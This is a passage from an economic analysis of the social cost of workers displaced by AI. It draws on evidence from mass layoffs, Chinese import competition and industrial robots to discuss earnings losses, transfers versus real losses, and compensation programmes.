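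Here *a* is the worker's own usual level of pay, *g* is what happened to everyone's pay that year, and *x* is the effect of age. The last term, *d*, is the gap that opens after displacement. It has a separate value for each year before and after the job loss, and is zero for workers who stayed. The full equation also allows high and low earners' pay to grow at different rates. Adding up the values of *d* over 20 years, discounted at 5 percent, gives the present value of the loss.

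The table shows the results by the national unemployment rate in the year of the layoff, with the equivalent for a $50,000 job.

| Unemployment rate | Loss in years of earlier pay | Loss on a $50,000 job |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 percent | 1.06 | $53,000 |
| 5 to 5.9 percent | 1.56 | $78,000 |
| 6 to 6.9 percent | 1.58 | $79,000 |
| 7 to 7.9 percent | 2.07 | $103,500 |
| 8 percent or more | 2.82 | $141,000 |

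In the example of the 100 workers, the company saves $30,000 a year per worker, worth about $232,000 over ten years. That covers even the largest loss in the table. But if the AI system cost $42,000 a year per worker instead of $20,000, the saving would be worth only about $62,000, and the replacement would fail the compensation test unless unemployment was below 5 percent.

Haveman and Weimer criticized researchers for assuming that losses last 20 years, arguing that most of the loss is over in about six. Davis and von Wachter extrapolated the second ten years for many workers from the rate at which the pay gap had been closing. But records for workers displaced in the early 1980s covered the full 20 years, and at the end their pay was still 15 to 20 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Six years is therefore too short a period for measuring the losses of long-serving workers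 in a mass layoff.

Men in their twenties who were displaced in an expansion lost 7.8 percent of their expected future earnings, while men in their forties lost 15.1 percent. But in a recession, both groups lost 22 percent.

Estimated losses also depend on the comparison group, and fell by about a quarter when researchers added people to it who had quit or had lost their jobs in smaller layoffs. *Why Do Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, notes that a few newer studies cast doubt on whether job loss itself causes large and persistent losses. But Davis and von Wachter report similar results when comparing everyone at mass-layoff firms with everyone at other firms, which removes the effect of the employer's choice of whom to dismiss.

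More recent data also show lasting losses. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied people in Washington State who lost long-held jobs between 2008 and 2010. Five years after losing their jobs, they earned 16 percent less than comparable workers and had lost about a year's pay in total.

Multiplying such losses by the number of layoffs in the country would overstate the harm. US employers made about 9 million layoffs per quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think that many of them, perhaps most, caused little hardship. Standard models of job search understate the harm, predicting losses less than a quarter as large as the real ones. Hafstead and Williams's model of pollution taxes is one of these, so it is a better guide to how many jobs move than to how much a worker loses when a job moves.

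### Workers displaced by technology

Steel mills laid off workers in the 1980s because demand had collapsed, and losing a job to a machine may be different. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a study in which Goldman Sachs economists tracked more than 20,000 Americans over four decades. Some had lost jobs in the occupations where technology was cutting employment fastest. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. They also took about a month longer than the other displaced workers to find work.

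The reason seems to be that the technology which eliminated the job also made the worker's skills less valuable elsewhere. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used online job advertisements to measure how the skills required in each occupation had changed. They attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lack the new skills move to lower-paying occupations that still use their old ones.

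People who keep their jobs can also lose. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared patent texts with descriptions of what workers do, then matched the results to US earnings records. Labour-saving technology predicted lower earnings and more job loss for all kinds of workers. Labour-augmenting technology raised total employment in an occupation, but older and highly paid workers already in it tended to lose.

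There is less evidence on AI itself, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022 and nobody can yet compare ten years of pay. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the fifth least exposed. This is only weak reassurance, because small differences are hard to detect. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) re-estimates the data behind one tracker of AI's effects, and its range for the effect of exposure on employment is from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of about 8 percent.

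Averages may also hide losses in particular groups. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), studies of online freelancing generally find lower demand or earnings for tasks such as writing and translation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found in August that adjustment so far was mainly in employment, not base pay. The employment decline is among young workers, many of whom firms never hired. The researchers caution that the pattern does not prove AI caused the decline.

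Many exposed workers look better placed to cope than the Pennsylvanians were. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates occupations by how well their workers could manage a move to another job. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt, while 6.1 million combine high exposure with low capacity. Older age is one factor that lowers this capacity. A related Brookings article cites evidence that people aged 55 to 64 who lost a job in the Great Recession were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44.

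### Where the missing pay goes

Under the counting rule, a pay cut reduces society's gain only if it reflects a fall in *V*, the value of what the worker does next. If the new employer pays less than the work is worth, the difference is a transfer. Which is more likely depends on why the pay fell.

**Time out of work** is the easiest part to classify. It is a social loss, minus the value of nonwork. Lachowska and colleagues could measure it because Washington State requires employers to report hours as well as earnings. Fewer hours explained virtually all the lost earnings in the first year after a layoff, but about 30 percent after five years, when lower hourly pay explained the rest.

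Society also loses **job-specific skill**. If a claims clerk who spent ten years learning one insurer's systems moves to a hotel job, that knowledge adds nothing to the clerk's output. But pay can also rise with long service because some employers underpay people early in their careers and overpay them later. If the insurer dismisses the clerk before the overpaid years, it keeps the deferred pay, which is a transfer rather than a social loss.

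**A poorer match** means the worker suits the new employer less well than the old one. If the worker was more productive in the old job, society loses the difference in output. But Lachowska and colleagues measure the value of a match by pay rather than output. They attribute to the match any pay above what the worker's usual earnings and the firm's usual pay would predict, so their figure may include pay that the old employer granted for other reasons.

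**Worker rent** covers all of these except idle time. Researchers can isolate one part of it, the employer premium, which is the extra pay that some firms give all their workers. They estimate it from people who change jobs. If workers who move from firm A to firm B usually gain 8 percent in pay, and workers who move the other way usually lose 8 percent, the difference is probably due to the firms.

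*Displacement Effects in Manufacturing* points out that some firms may pay a wage premium because they are more productive, or because they give workers a bigger share of the proceeds. Losing the first kind of premium lowers output, while losing the second transfers income from workers to others. French evidence favours the second explanation. In *Understanding the Reallocation of Displaced Workers to Firms*, Brandily, Hémet and Malgouyres (2022) found that displaced workers moved to productive firms that paid out a low share of their income in wages, so the workers had lost bargaining power more than productivity.

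Lost employer pay premiums explain less of the pay loss in the United States than in Europe. Lachowska and colleagues attribute 17 percent of the fall in hourly pay to lost premiums, 57 percent to the loss of a good match between worker and employer, and 26 percent to direct effects of displacement, including stigma and the loss of skill and seniority. Seventy percent of the displaced workers they studied moved to employers with equal or higher premiums and still took large pay cuts. In *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses*, Moore and Scott-Clayton attribute 24 percent of long-run earnings losses to lost premiums, and up to half for people laid off by manufacturers. In Europe, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022) found in *The Unequal Cost of Job Loss across Countries* that lost premiums accounted for 40 to 95 percent of the fall in wages.

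The table combines the two Washington breakdowns for a worker who used to earn $50,000 and is 16 percent, or $8,000 a year, worse off after five years.

| Part of the loss | Dollars a year | Does society lose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hours | 2,400 | Yes, less the value of the free time |
| Poorer match | 3,200 | Yes, if the worker was more productive in the old job |
| Employer premium | 950 | Only if the old firm was more productive |
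| Lost skill, seniority and stigma | 1,450 | Skill yes, deferred pay no; stigma only if it leads to less productive work |

If free time is worth half the wage, society certainly loses $1,200 of the first row. Society loses 15 percent of what the worker loses if the rest is a transfer, and $6,800, or 85 percent, if the rest is lost output. Earnings data alone cannot narrow that range much. For workers displaced by technology, the upper half seems more likely, because Braxton and Taska found them moving to occupations where they were missing fewer of the required skills but earned less.

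Under the counting rule, an analyst who starts from the insurer's saving still has to subtract the clerk's deferred pay, even though it is a transfer. But subtracting the pay that a new employer keeps, without adding that employer's gain, overstates the cost of displacement.

Losses also vary by country. Displaced workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lose three times as much as those in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because fewer of them find another job. Bertheau and colleagues report that spending on active labour market policies, such as training and job-search help, predicts a significant part of the difference. Some of the cost is therefore avoidable, and an analysis of AI that applies one country's losses to another could be wrong by a factor of three.

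### Deaths, illness and children

Illness and early death are real resource costs, and the best-known evidence on them again comes from Pennsylvania. Davis and von Wachter describe a 2009 study in which Daniel Sullivan and von Wachter linked the state's earnings records to Social Security death records. Among mature men who had lost stable jobs in the early 1980s, death rates rose by up to 100 percent in the short run and stayed above those of comparable workers for 20 years. If the increase were permanent, it would shorten their lives by 1 to 1.5 years.

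These deaths could matter as much as the lost pay. Suppose 3 in 1,000 men of that age die in an ordinary year, and an agency values preventing a death at $10 million. Doubling the death rate for one year then costs $30,000 per displaced worker. But Davis and von Wachter call the Pennsylvania figures a very bad case because the slump there was so deep. Studies in Sweden and Norway also found higher mortality in the years after job loss, despite universal health insurance, but they contain little evidence about the long run.

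Evidence on other illness is weaker. Surveys find more strokes and heart attacks after layoffs, but they rely on people's own reports, and poor health may have come before the job loss. Haveman and Weimer counted a rise in depression, but it added very little to their cost estimate.

Job loss also harms workers' children. Davis and von Wachter cite work by Ann Huff Stevens and Jessamyn Schaller showing that a parent's job loss lowers school achievement. They also cite a study which found that a lasting fall in fathers' earnings reduced their sons' later earnings. Haveman and Weimer's price includes this kind of harm, but an analysis of only the worker's pay leaves it out.

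### Is labour-displacing technology good for labour?

In August 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attacked a Brookings report in which three MIT economists argued for "pro-worker" AI. ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* argues that society should judge a technology by its effect on everyone, not on one firm or one group of workers. If fewer electricians can install the same cable, the others can do something else, and the country has more of both.

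This is right as a point about cost-benefit analysis, provided the others do something worth more than the machine costs. Kogan and colleagues' results also support ITIF's case, because even technology that augments labour leaves some workers worse off, and avoiding displacement would therefore not protect everyone.

ITIF's account of what happens to displaced workers is less convincing. It compares displacement to sore muscles after exercise, "a temporary symptom of progress". It cites official figures showing that about 66 percent of long-serving displaced workers had found new jobs and most of those in full-time work earned at least as much as before. Later that month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics updated these figures in its *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026). Re-employment was steady at 66.1 percent, but the share of re-employed full-time workers who earned as much or more had dropped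 from 62 percent to 49 percent. About 780,000 of the 3.3 million displaced workers, or roughly one in four, were therefore in full-time jobs that paid at least as much as the ones they had lost.

The survey overstates lasting losses because some of the 3.3 million had lost their jobs only weeks earlier and would find others. It also understates losses because it has no comparison group. Someone who lost a $50,000 job three years ago and earns $50,000 today counts as fully recovered. If former colleagues have had raises of 4 percent a year, they now earn about $56,200, and the displaced worker is 11 percent behind. Davis and von Wachter's comparison captures that gap. More than a decade after a layoff in good years, it was still about 10 percent.

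ITIF also holds that many skills transfer easily between industries. In Pennsylvania, displaced manufacturing workers who found new manufacturing jobs were still 18 to 20 percent behind in earnings after six years, even if they stayed in the same narrow industry. Those who left manufacturing were 38 percent behind.

Machines may take many dull or painful jobs, and some of the people who hold them would be happier elsewhere. But a butcher who dislikes the work and stays in it presumably regards the alternatives as worse, and a layoff forces the butcher into one of them. The Goldman economists found that displaced workers moved into more routine work, and Davis and von Wachter found no sign that they had traded lower pay for steadier jobs.

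ITIF doesn't deny that displacement hurts, and proposes better training and adjustment policy. Training does help, but in the Goldman data, people who took vocational or technical courses within three years had only about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade, a small part of a gap of nearly 10 points. A researcher interviewed by the Harvard Gazette (2025) also reported that training raised earnings for people from both high- and low-exposure occupations, though returns could fall if many people trained for the same jobs. ITIF's title is defensible for workers as a whole over a long period, if cheaper goods and new work reach them, but the evidence is against it for long-serving employees who lose their jobs to software.

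### When a whole occupation is affected at once

These studies compare displaced workers with workers who kept their jobs, so they miss any loss that both groups share. If AI cut the pay of every bookkeeper in the country by 10 percent, a study comparing dismissed bookkeepers with the rest would miss that 10 percent. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who had stayed at the same firms, the estimated loss fell by about a fifth, because the people who stayed had lost pay too.

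The displaced workers in these studies were also looking for jobs while most people in their line of work were still employed. Even in 1983, mass layoffs displaced only about 5 percent of the long-serving men in Davis and von Wachter's data. A steelworker could hope to find another factory job and lose 20 percent of his earnings instead of 38, but a bookkeeper could not hope to find another bookkeeping job if every employer bought the same software.

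Each extra percentage point of unemployment adds about 0.23 years of pay to a displaced worker's loss. Extending that relationship to 15 percent unemployment gives a loss of nearly four years' pay. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because unemployment in the data never rose above 10 percent and explains only about a quarter of the variation in losses between years. If AI made the economy grow quickly, pay might rise in work that AI cannot do, and displaced workers might find better jobs than the steelworkers did.

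The workers who fared worst may also be missing from the estimates. About 20 percent of the long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left their firms never had earnings in the state again, and Jacobson and colleagues excluded anyone who went a full calendar year without pay. Some of these people had retired, moved away or started businesses. The records do not show how many looked for work and couldn't find it.

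## Chinese imports: large local losses inside a small national gain

Research on Chinese imports compares whole local economies, so it captures some of the shared losses that layoff studies miss. When a furniture town loses its factories, the comparison includes the hairdressers' lost customers as well as the factory workers' lost wages. Trade with China is also the best-measured case of a change that made a country richer overall while some of its people lost heavily.

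### Measuring a town's exposure

Chinese goods rose from 0.6 percent of US spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6 percent in 2007, while the share of working-age Americans employed in manufacturing fell from 12.6 to 8.4 percent. Machines were also replacing factory workers in those years, so the two trends alone are weak evidence that imports caused the decline. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, therefore divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work, and compared zones that faced a lot of Chinese competition with zones that faced little.

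Nobody records which town's chairs an imported chair replaces. The three economists shared out each industry's extra imports among the zones according to where the industry's workers were:

exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (zone's share of the industry's US jobs × rise in Chinese imports) ÷ workers in the zone

Suppose 100,000 Americans make furniture and imports of Chinese furniture rise by $500 million. A town with 10,000 workers, 4,000 of them in furniture, has 4 percent of the industry's jobs. Its share of the increase is $20 million, so its exposure is $2,000 per worker. A town of the same size that makes aircraft parts, which China doesn't sell to the United States in this example, has an exposure of zero.

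Imports also rise when Americans want more of a product, and that may help American producers too. To exclude such cases, Autor and colleagues used only the part of the increase that they could predict from China's sales of the same products to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. If Chinese sales grow in all these countries at once, Chinese factories have probably become cheaper or better. The method would mislead if all the rich countries had wanted more of the same goods at the same time, but the results changed little when the economists left out computers, building materials or clothing.

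### Jobs, pay and benefit claims

For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job fell by 0.6 percentage points, and the share with any job fell by 0.77 points. If the furniture town has 15,000 working-age adults, that means about 230 fewer people in work than in the aircraft town. Only a quarter of the fall in employment showed up as unemployment, and the rest came from people who had stopped looking for work. Employment fell almost three times as much among people who had never been to college as among those who had.

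Autor and colleagues found no clear effect on population, though economists had expected people to leave for places with more work. Other local employers did not take on the displaced workers either. Average weekly pay fell by about 0.76 percent per $1,000 of imports. The fall was outside manufacturing, where former factory workers were competing for jobs and families had less to spend. Factory pay held steady, perhaps because the lowest-paid workers lost their jobs first.

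About one in ten of the people who lost work went onto federal disability insurance, which most recipients keep until they retire or die. Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (2025) reports further harms that don't appear in wage records. In exposed regions, more children grew up in poor single-parent households, and more working-age adults, mainly men, died of drug overdoses.

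### The towns regained jobs, and the workers mostly did not

The rapid growth in China's share of the US market ended around 2010, so later data can show whether the exposed areas recovered. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) followed them to 2019 in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*. Manufacturing employment kept falling, and 86 percent of the loss showed up as a drop in the overall employment rate. Only immigrants and native-born people aged 25 to 39 moved away in noticeable numbers. Areas with few college graduates or a narrow range of industries did worst.

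The same economists looked for a precedent in the coal industry, where employment collapsed after 1980. Employment rates in mining areas were still lower a quarter-century later, and their populations did not shrink measurably until after 2000. Coal's decline affected far fewer places, but it suggests that slow recovery is not unique to trade with China.

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) linked census data to employers' pay records to follow both individuals and places from 2000 to 2019. It compared commuting zones whose exposure to Chinese imports differed by one standard deviation. By 2019 the more exposed zone had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 1.4 percent of its original working-age population and gained other jobs equal to 3.5 percent. Judged only by the number of jobs, the place had more than recovered.

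But the population had grown faster than the number of jobs, and the share of adults in work was still about one percentage point lower. The new jobs went largely to people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. College graduates accounted for more than 95 percent of the net gain. Many of the new jobs were in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants, in industries that tend to pay the same worker less. The former factory workers were more likely to be out of work. They were also less likely to have found a job in another zone, contrary to what economists had assumed.

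This is a reason to be careful about using Bartik's method in a cost-benefit analysis, because it puts a value on each job instead of on each worker's loss. It would count a nursing job added in 2018 as partly offsetting a furniture job lost in 2003. That is reasonable when measuring the town's loss, but the furniture worker lost just as much as if the hospital had never expanded.

### From local gaps to a national total

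Like the comparisons of regulated counties, all these findings are differences between places, which can't show whether the country gained. *You Autor Know*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, rightly argues that readers have widely mistaken local gaps for a national effect. Suppose cheaper goods are worth $300 a year to everybody and competition costs each person in the furniture town $500. People in the furniture town are $200 worse off and people in the aircraft town are $300 better off, a gap of $500. If cheaper goods were worth $800, both towns would gain, and the gap would still be $500.

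To estimate the national effect, economists fit a model of the whole economy to the data, run it with and without China's growth, and compare people's welfare in the two runs. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019), in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, divided the United States into more than a thousand labour markets, each an industry in a state, and made it difficult for workers to move between them. In their model, Chinese competition removed about 0.55 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. The 2013 estimate for the same years was 0.98 million, on the assumption that local gaps add up to a national loss. The country gains overall in the model, but the effects differ across labour markets.

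Galle, Rodríguez-Clare and Yi (2017), in *Slicing the Pie*, modeled workers as better at some industries than at others, so a person who has to change industry may have to accept lower pay. In their model, the average American also gained, but the worst-hit groups lost up to five times the average gain.

The most optimistic result comes from the model with some of the highest moving costs. Artuc, Chaudhuri and McLaren (2010), in *Trade Shocks and Labor Adjustment*, estimated what it costs Americans to change industry from how few did so when pay was better elsewhere. The costs were high, so when the economists simulated an opening to trade, wages in the newly exposed industry fell sharply and workers left it slowly. Yet nobody was worse off over a lifetime. They attribute this to the wide variation in moving costs, which leads many people to change industries every year regardless of trade.

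Kim and Vogel's *Trade and Welfare Across Local Labor Markets* accounts for the possibility that people who lose a job may not find another, which simpler models leave out. They use a formula to infer welfare from changes in employment, unemployment and the industries in which people look for work. They applied it to permanent normal trade relations, the status that ended the yearly risk of much higher US tariffs on Chinese goods. A later version, *Trade and Welfare (Across Local Labor Markets)*, follows workers from where they started and allows for moves between regions.

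| Study | Result for the country | Who loses, and how much |
|---|---|---|
| Artuc and colleagues | Gain, in a simulated opening to trade | Nobody, over a lifetime |
| Caliendo and colleagues | Gain | Differs by state and industry |
| Galle and colleagues | Gain | Some groups lose up to five times the average gain |
| Kim and Vogel | Compares places, so gives no total | Areas at the 90th percentile of exposure end up 3.1 percentage points worse off than those at the 10th |
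| Autor and colleagues, 2021 | Small gain | A substantial fraction of commuting zones lose real income |

The result in the last row accounts for lower shop prices and holds even with generous estimates of how much consumers saved. In the same paper, Autor and colleagues found that standard models produce only a quarter of the spread in regional incomes seen in the data, so a model can be right on average and still greatly understate the losses of those who lose.

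### Three assumptions behind the total

How a model treats people without work matters most. Galle and colleagues tried a version of their model in which workers could leave employment for unpaid work at home, and it hardly changed the result. In such a model, people stay at home only if they prefer it to a job at the new wage, so their loss can't be larger than the pay cut. For someone earning $32,000, roughly the average pay of those affected in the 2013 study, a fall of 0.76 percent is about $240 a year.

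Somebody who wants a job at the going wage and cannot get one loses much more. Autor and colleagues estimated this loss in 2013 from *η*, which measures how strongly people's working hours respond to pay:

loss = annual pay ÷ (1 + *η*)

With *η* at 0.5, the loss is two-thirds of pay, or about $21,000 on a salary of $32,000. The remaining third is the value of nonwork, which Haveman and Weimer put at half of pay. A lost factory job therefore costs society $240 a year if the worker chose to leave and about $21,000 if not. The economists estimated that lower wages would explain only about a quarter of the fall in employment, and treated the rest as involuntary.

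They estimated the total loss from involuntary joblessness at $112 a year for each American by 2007. They added $33 for the economic activity lost when the government raises taxes to pay for more benefits. They left out the lower wages of people who still had jobs because these were arguably a change in prices, like the bookkeepers' lower pay. That seems right if the employers' gain is counted in the national total.

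Moving costs are a different problem because nobody observes them directly. If factory workers could earn $10,000 a year more in another industry and few of them switch, something must be holding them back. It may be the cost of retraining, which takes up teachers' time and the workers' own. Or the workers may like their town and want to live near their parents. Workers who stay for that reason lose only pay, since they already enjoyed living there before the imports came, while those who leave lose the town as well. Both kinds of cost belong in a welfare total, but GDP leaves out the loss of the town, and a training grant can reduce only the cost of retraining.

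Artuc and colleagues' result depends on how often workers change industries for reasons of their own. Suppose imports cut furniture workers' pay by $2,000 a year, and cheaper goods are worth $1,000 a year to each person. A furniture worker is then $1,000 a year worse off while in the industry and $1,000 a year better off after leaving for a job at the old pay. If one in five leaves each year and never returns, the average furniture worker gains $12,600 in present value, at a discount rate of 5 percent and ignoring retirement. If only one in a hundred leaves each year, the average worker loses $14,000. The average worker breaks even if one in twenty leaves each year.

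Artuc and colleagues estimated mobility from surveys of American workers of all kinds between 1976 and 2001. The people Autor and colleagues followed after 2000 behaved differently. Exposure to imports made factory workers less likely to take a job in another area, and other local industries did little to absorb them. The 2025 study therefore supports models with less movement between places and more lasting joblessness. This evidence makes it hard to believe that nobody was worse off over a lifetime.

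The length of the transition can also determine whether the gains from trade exceed the losses. The losses fade as the affected workers retire or die, but the gains should continue. Suppose the losses are $145 a year per American, the figure from the 2013 study, and cheaper goods are worth $50 a year per American for ever, or about 0.2 percent of average income in 2007. At a 5 percent discount rate, the gain has a present value of $1,000. The losses have a present value of about $740 if they last six years and about $1,800 if they last 20. They equal the gain if they last a little under nine years, and the exposed areas were still behind nine years after the import surge had levelled off.

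A larger gain makes the duration almost irrelevant, but estimates of the gain vary widely. An early draft of *The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2015) put the gain in US welfare at 0.2 percent in the short run and 6.7 percent in the long run, or about $50 and $1,600 a year per person at 2007 incomes. The draft also estimated about a million lost jobs, nearly twice the published number, so its percentages are more useful for showing how much the time horizon matters than as estimates.

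### What the losers received

Any net gain passes the potential compensation test, which requires only that the winners could have compensated the losers. Unlike most changes, the rise in Chinese imports was covered by a programme that was supposed to compensate the losers. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) gives retraining and income support to American workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade.

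Autor and colleagues estimated how Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and other benefits responded to Chinese imports. For each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, annual wage income fell by $549 per working-age adult, or about $350 per resident. Government benefits rose by a total of $58 per resident, replacing about a sixth of the loss. TAA, the programme for workers who lose jobs to imports, rose by 23 cents, or about seven cents for every $100 of lost pay, and this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Disability insurance, though meant for people too ill to work, rose much more, by over $8. Medical benefits rose by about $18, though this estimate is imprecise.

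The small sums might mean that assistance doesn't work, or that too few people got it. The evidence on training favours the second explanation. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) uses differences in leniency among the officials who decide TAA petitions to compare similar workers whose petitions succeeded or failed. Those whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Davis and von Wachter estimate that a worker earning $50,000 a year loses about that much in a mass layoff in good times, and nearly three times as much in a deep slump.

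TAA has also included wage insurance for displaced workers aged 50 or over who took a new job at lower pay. It paid up to half the difference in pay for up to two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), compared people on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the long run, and the programme paid for itself.

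Most of a wage insurance payment is a transfer, so the benefit to society has to come from getting people back to work sooner. Suppose a worker loses a $50,000 job, takes one paying $42,000, and receives $4,000 a year for two years. If the insurance brings the worker back ten weeks earlier, society gains about $8,100 of output and loses free time worth half as much, for a net gain of about $4,000. Raising the $8,000 in tax costs about $3,200 in discouraged economic activity, at the 40 cents per dollar that Autor and colleagues assume. The benefit slightly exceeds the cost, but it would not if the worker returned only a week or two earlier.

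The insurance does nothing for people who never find another job, and they account for much of the loss in the import studies.

### From factory towns to occupations

Some of the damage in the furniture towns occurred because factories making the same few products stood close together. When they shut, there was little other work and people had less money to spend in the shops. Bookkeepers and translators are spread across the country. If a city of 200,000 workers loses 500 bookkeeping jobs, its restaurants will lose few customers, house prices will hold up and other employers will still be hiring. AI should therefore cause smaller losses among the neighbours of the people it displaces. Many of the workers exposed to AI also have degrees, and in the areas exposed to Chinese imports, employment fell much less among people who had been to college.

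Moving away helps less, however, if employers everywhere buy the same software. The towns exposed to Chinese imports adjusted mainly as young people took first jobs in different industries from their parents, often after college. That may work less well with AI, because the clearest signs of its effect on employment so far are among young workers.

Chinese imports and AI also differ in who receives the money that used to go to wages. When a furniture factory closed in North Carolina, part of the carpenter's pay went to a worker in China, whose gain the US totals leave out. With AI, part of the old wage becomes the vendor's profit, which counts as a national gain only if the vendor is in the same country. Suppose the company in the 100-worker example pays $2 million for its AI system, half of it pure profit for the vendor, and the displaced workers go on to produce $1.5 million a year. If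 the vendor is in the same country, the real cost is $1 million and the country gains $500,000. If the vendor is abroad, the cost is the full $2 million and the country loses $500,000. A system from an American vendor can therefore pass a cost-benefit test in the United States and fail one in a country that imports it.

The problem of the two towns will be worse when the 2013 method is applied to AI. The method worked because some places made furniture and others made aircraft parts. If every city has its share of bookkeepers, exposure to AI will be nearly the same everywhere, and comparing cities will show only a small gap even if bookkeepers nationwide have lost a great deal.

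## Industrial robots: when automation can cost more than it saves

In the earlier cases, regulation, a slump or foreign competition eliminated the jobs, and the dispute was over how to value what the workers lost. With automation, employers decide which jobs go and how quickly by comparing wages with the price of machines. If wages are a poor guide to what the labour is worth elsewhere, employers may automate jobs that society would be better off not automating. Displacement then reduces the total gain from the machines as well as dividing it unequally.

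### What robots did to local jobs and pay

The International Federation of Robotics defines an industrial robot as a machine that works without a human operator and can be reprogrammed for several tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. This excludes looms and cranes. The number of robots in the United States and western Europe quadrupled between 1993 and 2007. In the United States, the increase was one robot for every thousand workers. The car industry had 38 percent of the robots.

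*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated the effect of robots on commuting zones with nearly the same method that Autor and colleagues had used for Chinese imports. American firms might buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs, such as bad labour relations, so the study relied on the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them.

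Between 1990 and 2007, the employment rate in a zone with average exposure to robots fell by 0.39 percentage points, and wages fell by 0.77 percent, relative to a zone with no exposure. This amounts to about six jobs lost per robot, including jobs in shops and on building sites that depended on factory workers' spending. But a local comparison leaves out what the rest of the country gains from cheaper goods and higher profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo included those gains by modeling trade between zones. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent, a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot.

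The location of the car industry explains two-thirds of the variation in exposure, so the estimates could reflect the decline of car towns. They hold up fairly well against this concern. Robots in other industries had similar effects, leaving out Detroit changed little, and employment and wages in the exposed zones had followed a similar path to those elsewhere between 1970 and 1990. Investment in computers and other equipment had no such negative effect.

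These figures combine transfers with real losses. Suppose 1,000 workers earn $50,000 each and their employers install one robot. On the national estimates, pay falls by $210 a year per worker, or $210,000 in total, and the 3.3 people who lose their jobs lose about $165,000 in pay. More than half of the workers' loss is a pay cut for people still in work, and employers and customers gain that money. The lost jobs are harder to classify because, as with Chinese imports, the loss depends on whether people chose to stop working. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model they did, so the workers' loss is little more than the pay cut.

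Results from elsewhere are milder. *Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022), a study of European regions, cites research finding that robots reduced employment but not wages in six EU countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe a study by Graetz and Michaels that compared industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers.

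Even the American evidence is mixed. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) links greater exposure to robots between 2004 and 2016 to more employment among older workers and fewer applications for disability insurance. Chinese imports, by contrast, increased disability claims. Robots may have taken over work that was wearing people out, and the European study cites American research that found fewer workplace injuries where robots spread. Avoiding injuries benefits society, so a cost-benefit analysis should include it along with the lost jobs.

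Robots are also a narrow form of automation. In the disability study, an area's exposure to robots had a correlation of only about 0.15 with its share of routine jobs, the usual measure of how much work software and machines could take over. The number of jobs lost per robot is therefore a poor forecast of AI's effects. Economists' theories of robots and routine work are more useful because they identify the conditions under which automation goes too far.

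### Machines that cost more than the labour they free

Under the counting rule, the company gains *W − C* from each job it automates and society gains *V − C*. Both gains are positive when the company automates the jobs of the 100 workers who move from $50,000 jobs to $40,000 ones, because the AI system costs only $20,000 per worker.

Now suppose the system costs $42,000 a year. The company still saves $8,000 a year by replacing the worker. But the country uses $42,000 of chips, electricity and engineering to free labour worth $40,000, and is $2,000 a year worse off.

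Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that such cases are common because employers look for them. For example, a machine could do either of two jobs for $42,000 a year. Equally capable people hold both jobs, but one pays $40,000 and the other pays $50,000, perhaps because of a union contract, a licensing rule, or extra pay meant to keep people working hard. The employer automates only the $50,000 job.

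Removing overpaid jobs makes the economy less efficient in this case. Firms hire until the last worker adds just enough to cover the wage, so the last person hired into a $50,000 job adds $50,000 of output but would add only $40,000 in a $40,000 job. The high wage has already left too few people in the $50,000 job, and automation moves more of them out.

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the premium by comparing the pay of similar people across industries and occupations in 1980, and by looking at how much pay people lost after a layoff. High pay might compensate for danger or discomfort, in which case a worker who moves to a safer, worse-paid job has not lost much. They therefore also used quit rates, since workers tend to stay in a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere, but have no such reason to stay in one where the extra pay only makes up for hazards. The measures imply that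 automation pushed workers out of jobs paying between 19 and 45 percent more than their next-best option, with a central estimate of 35 percent.

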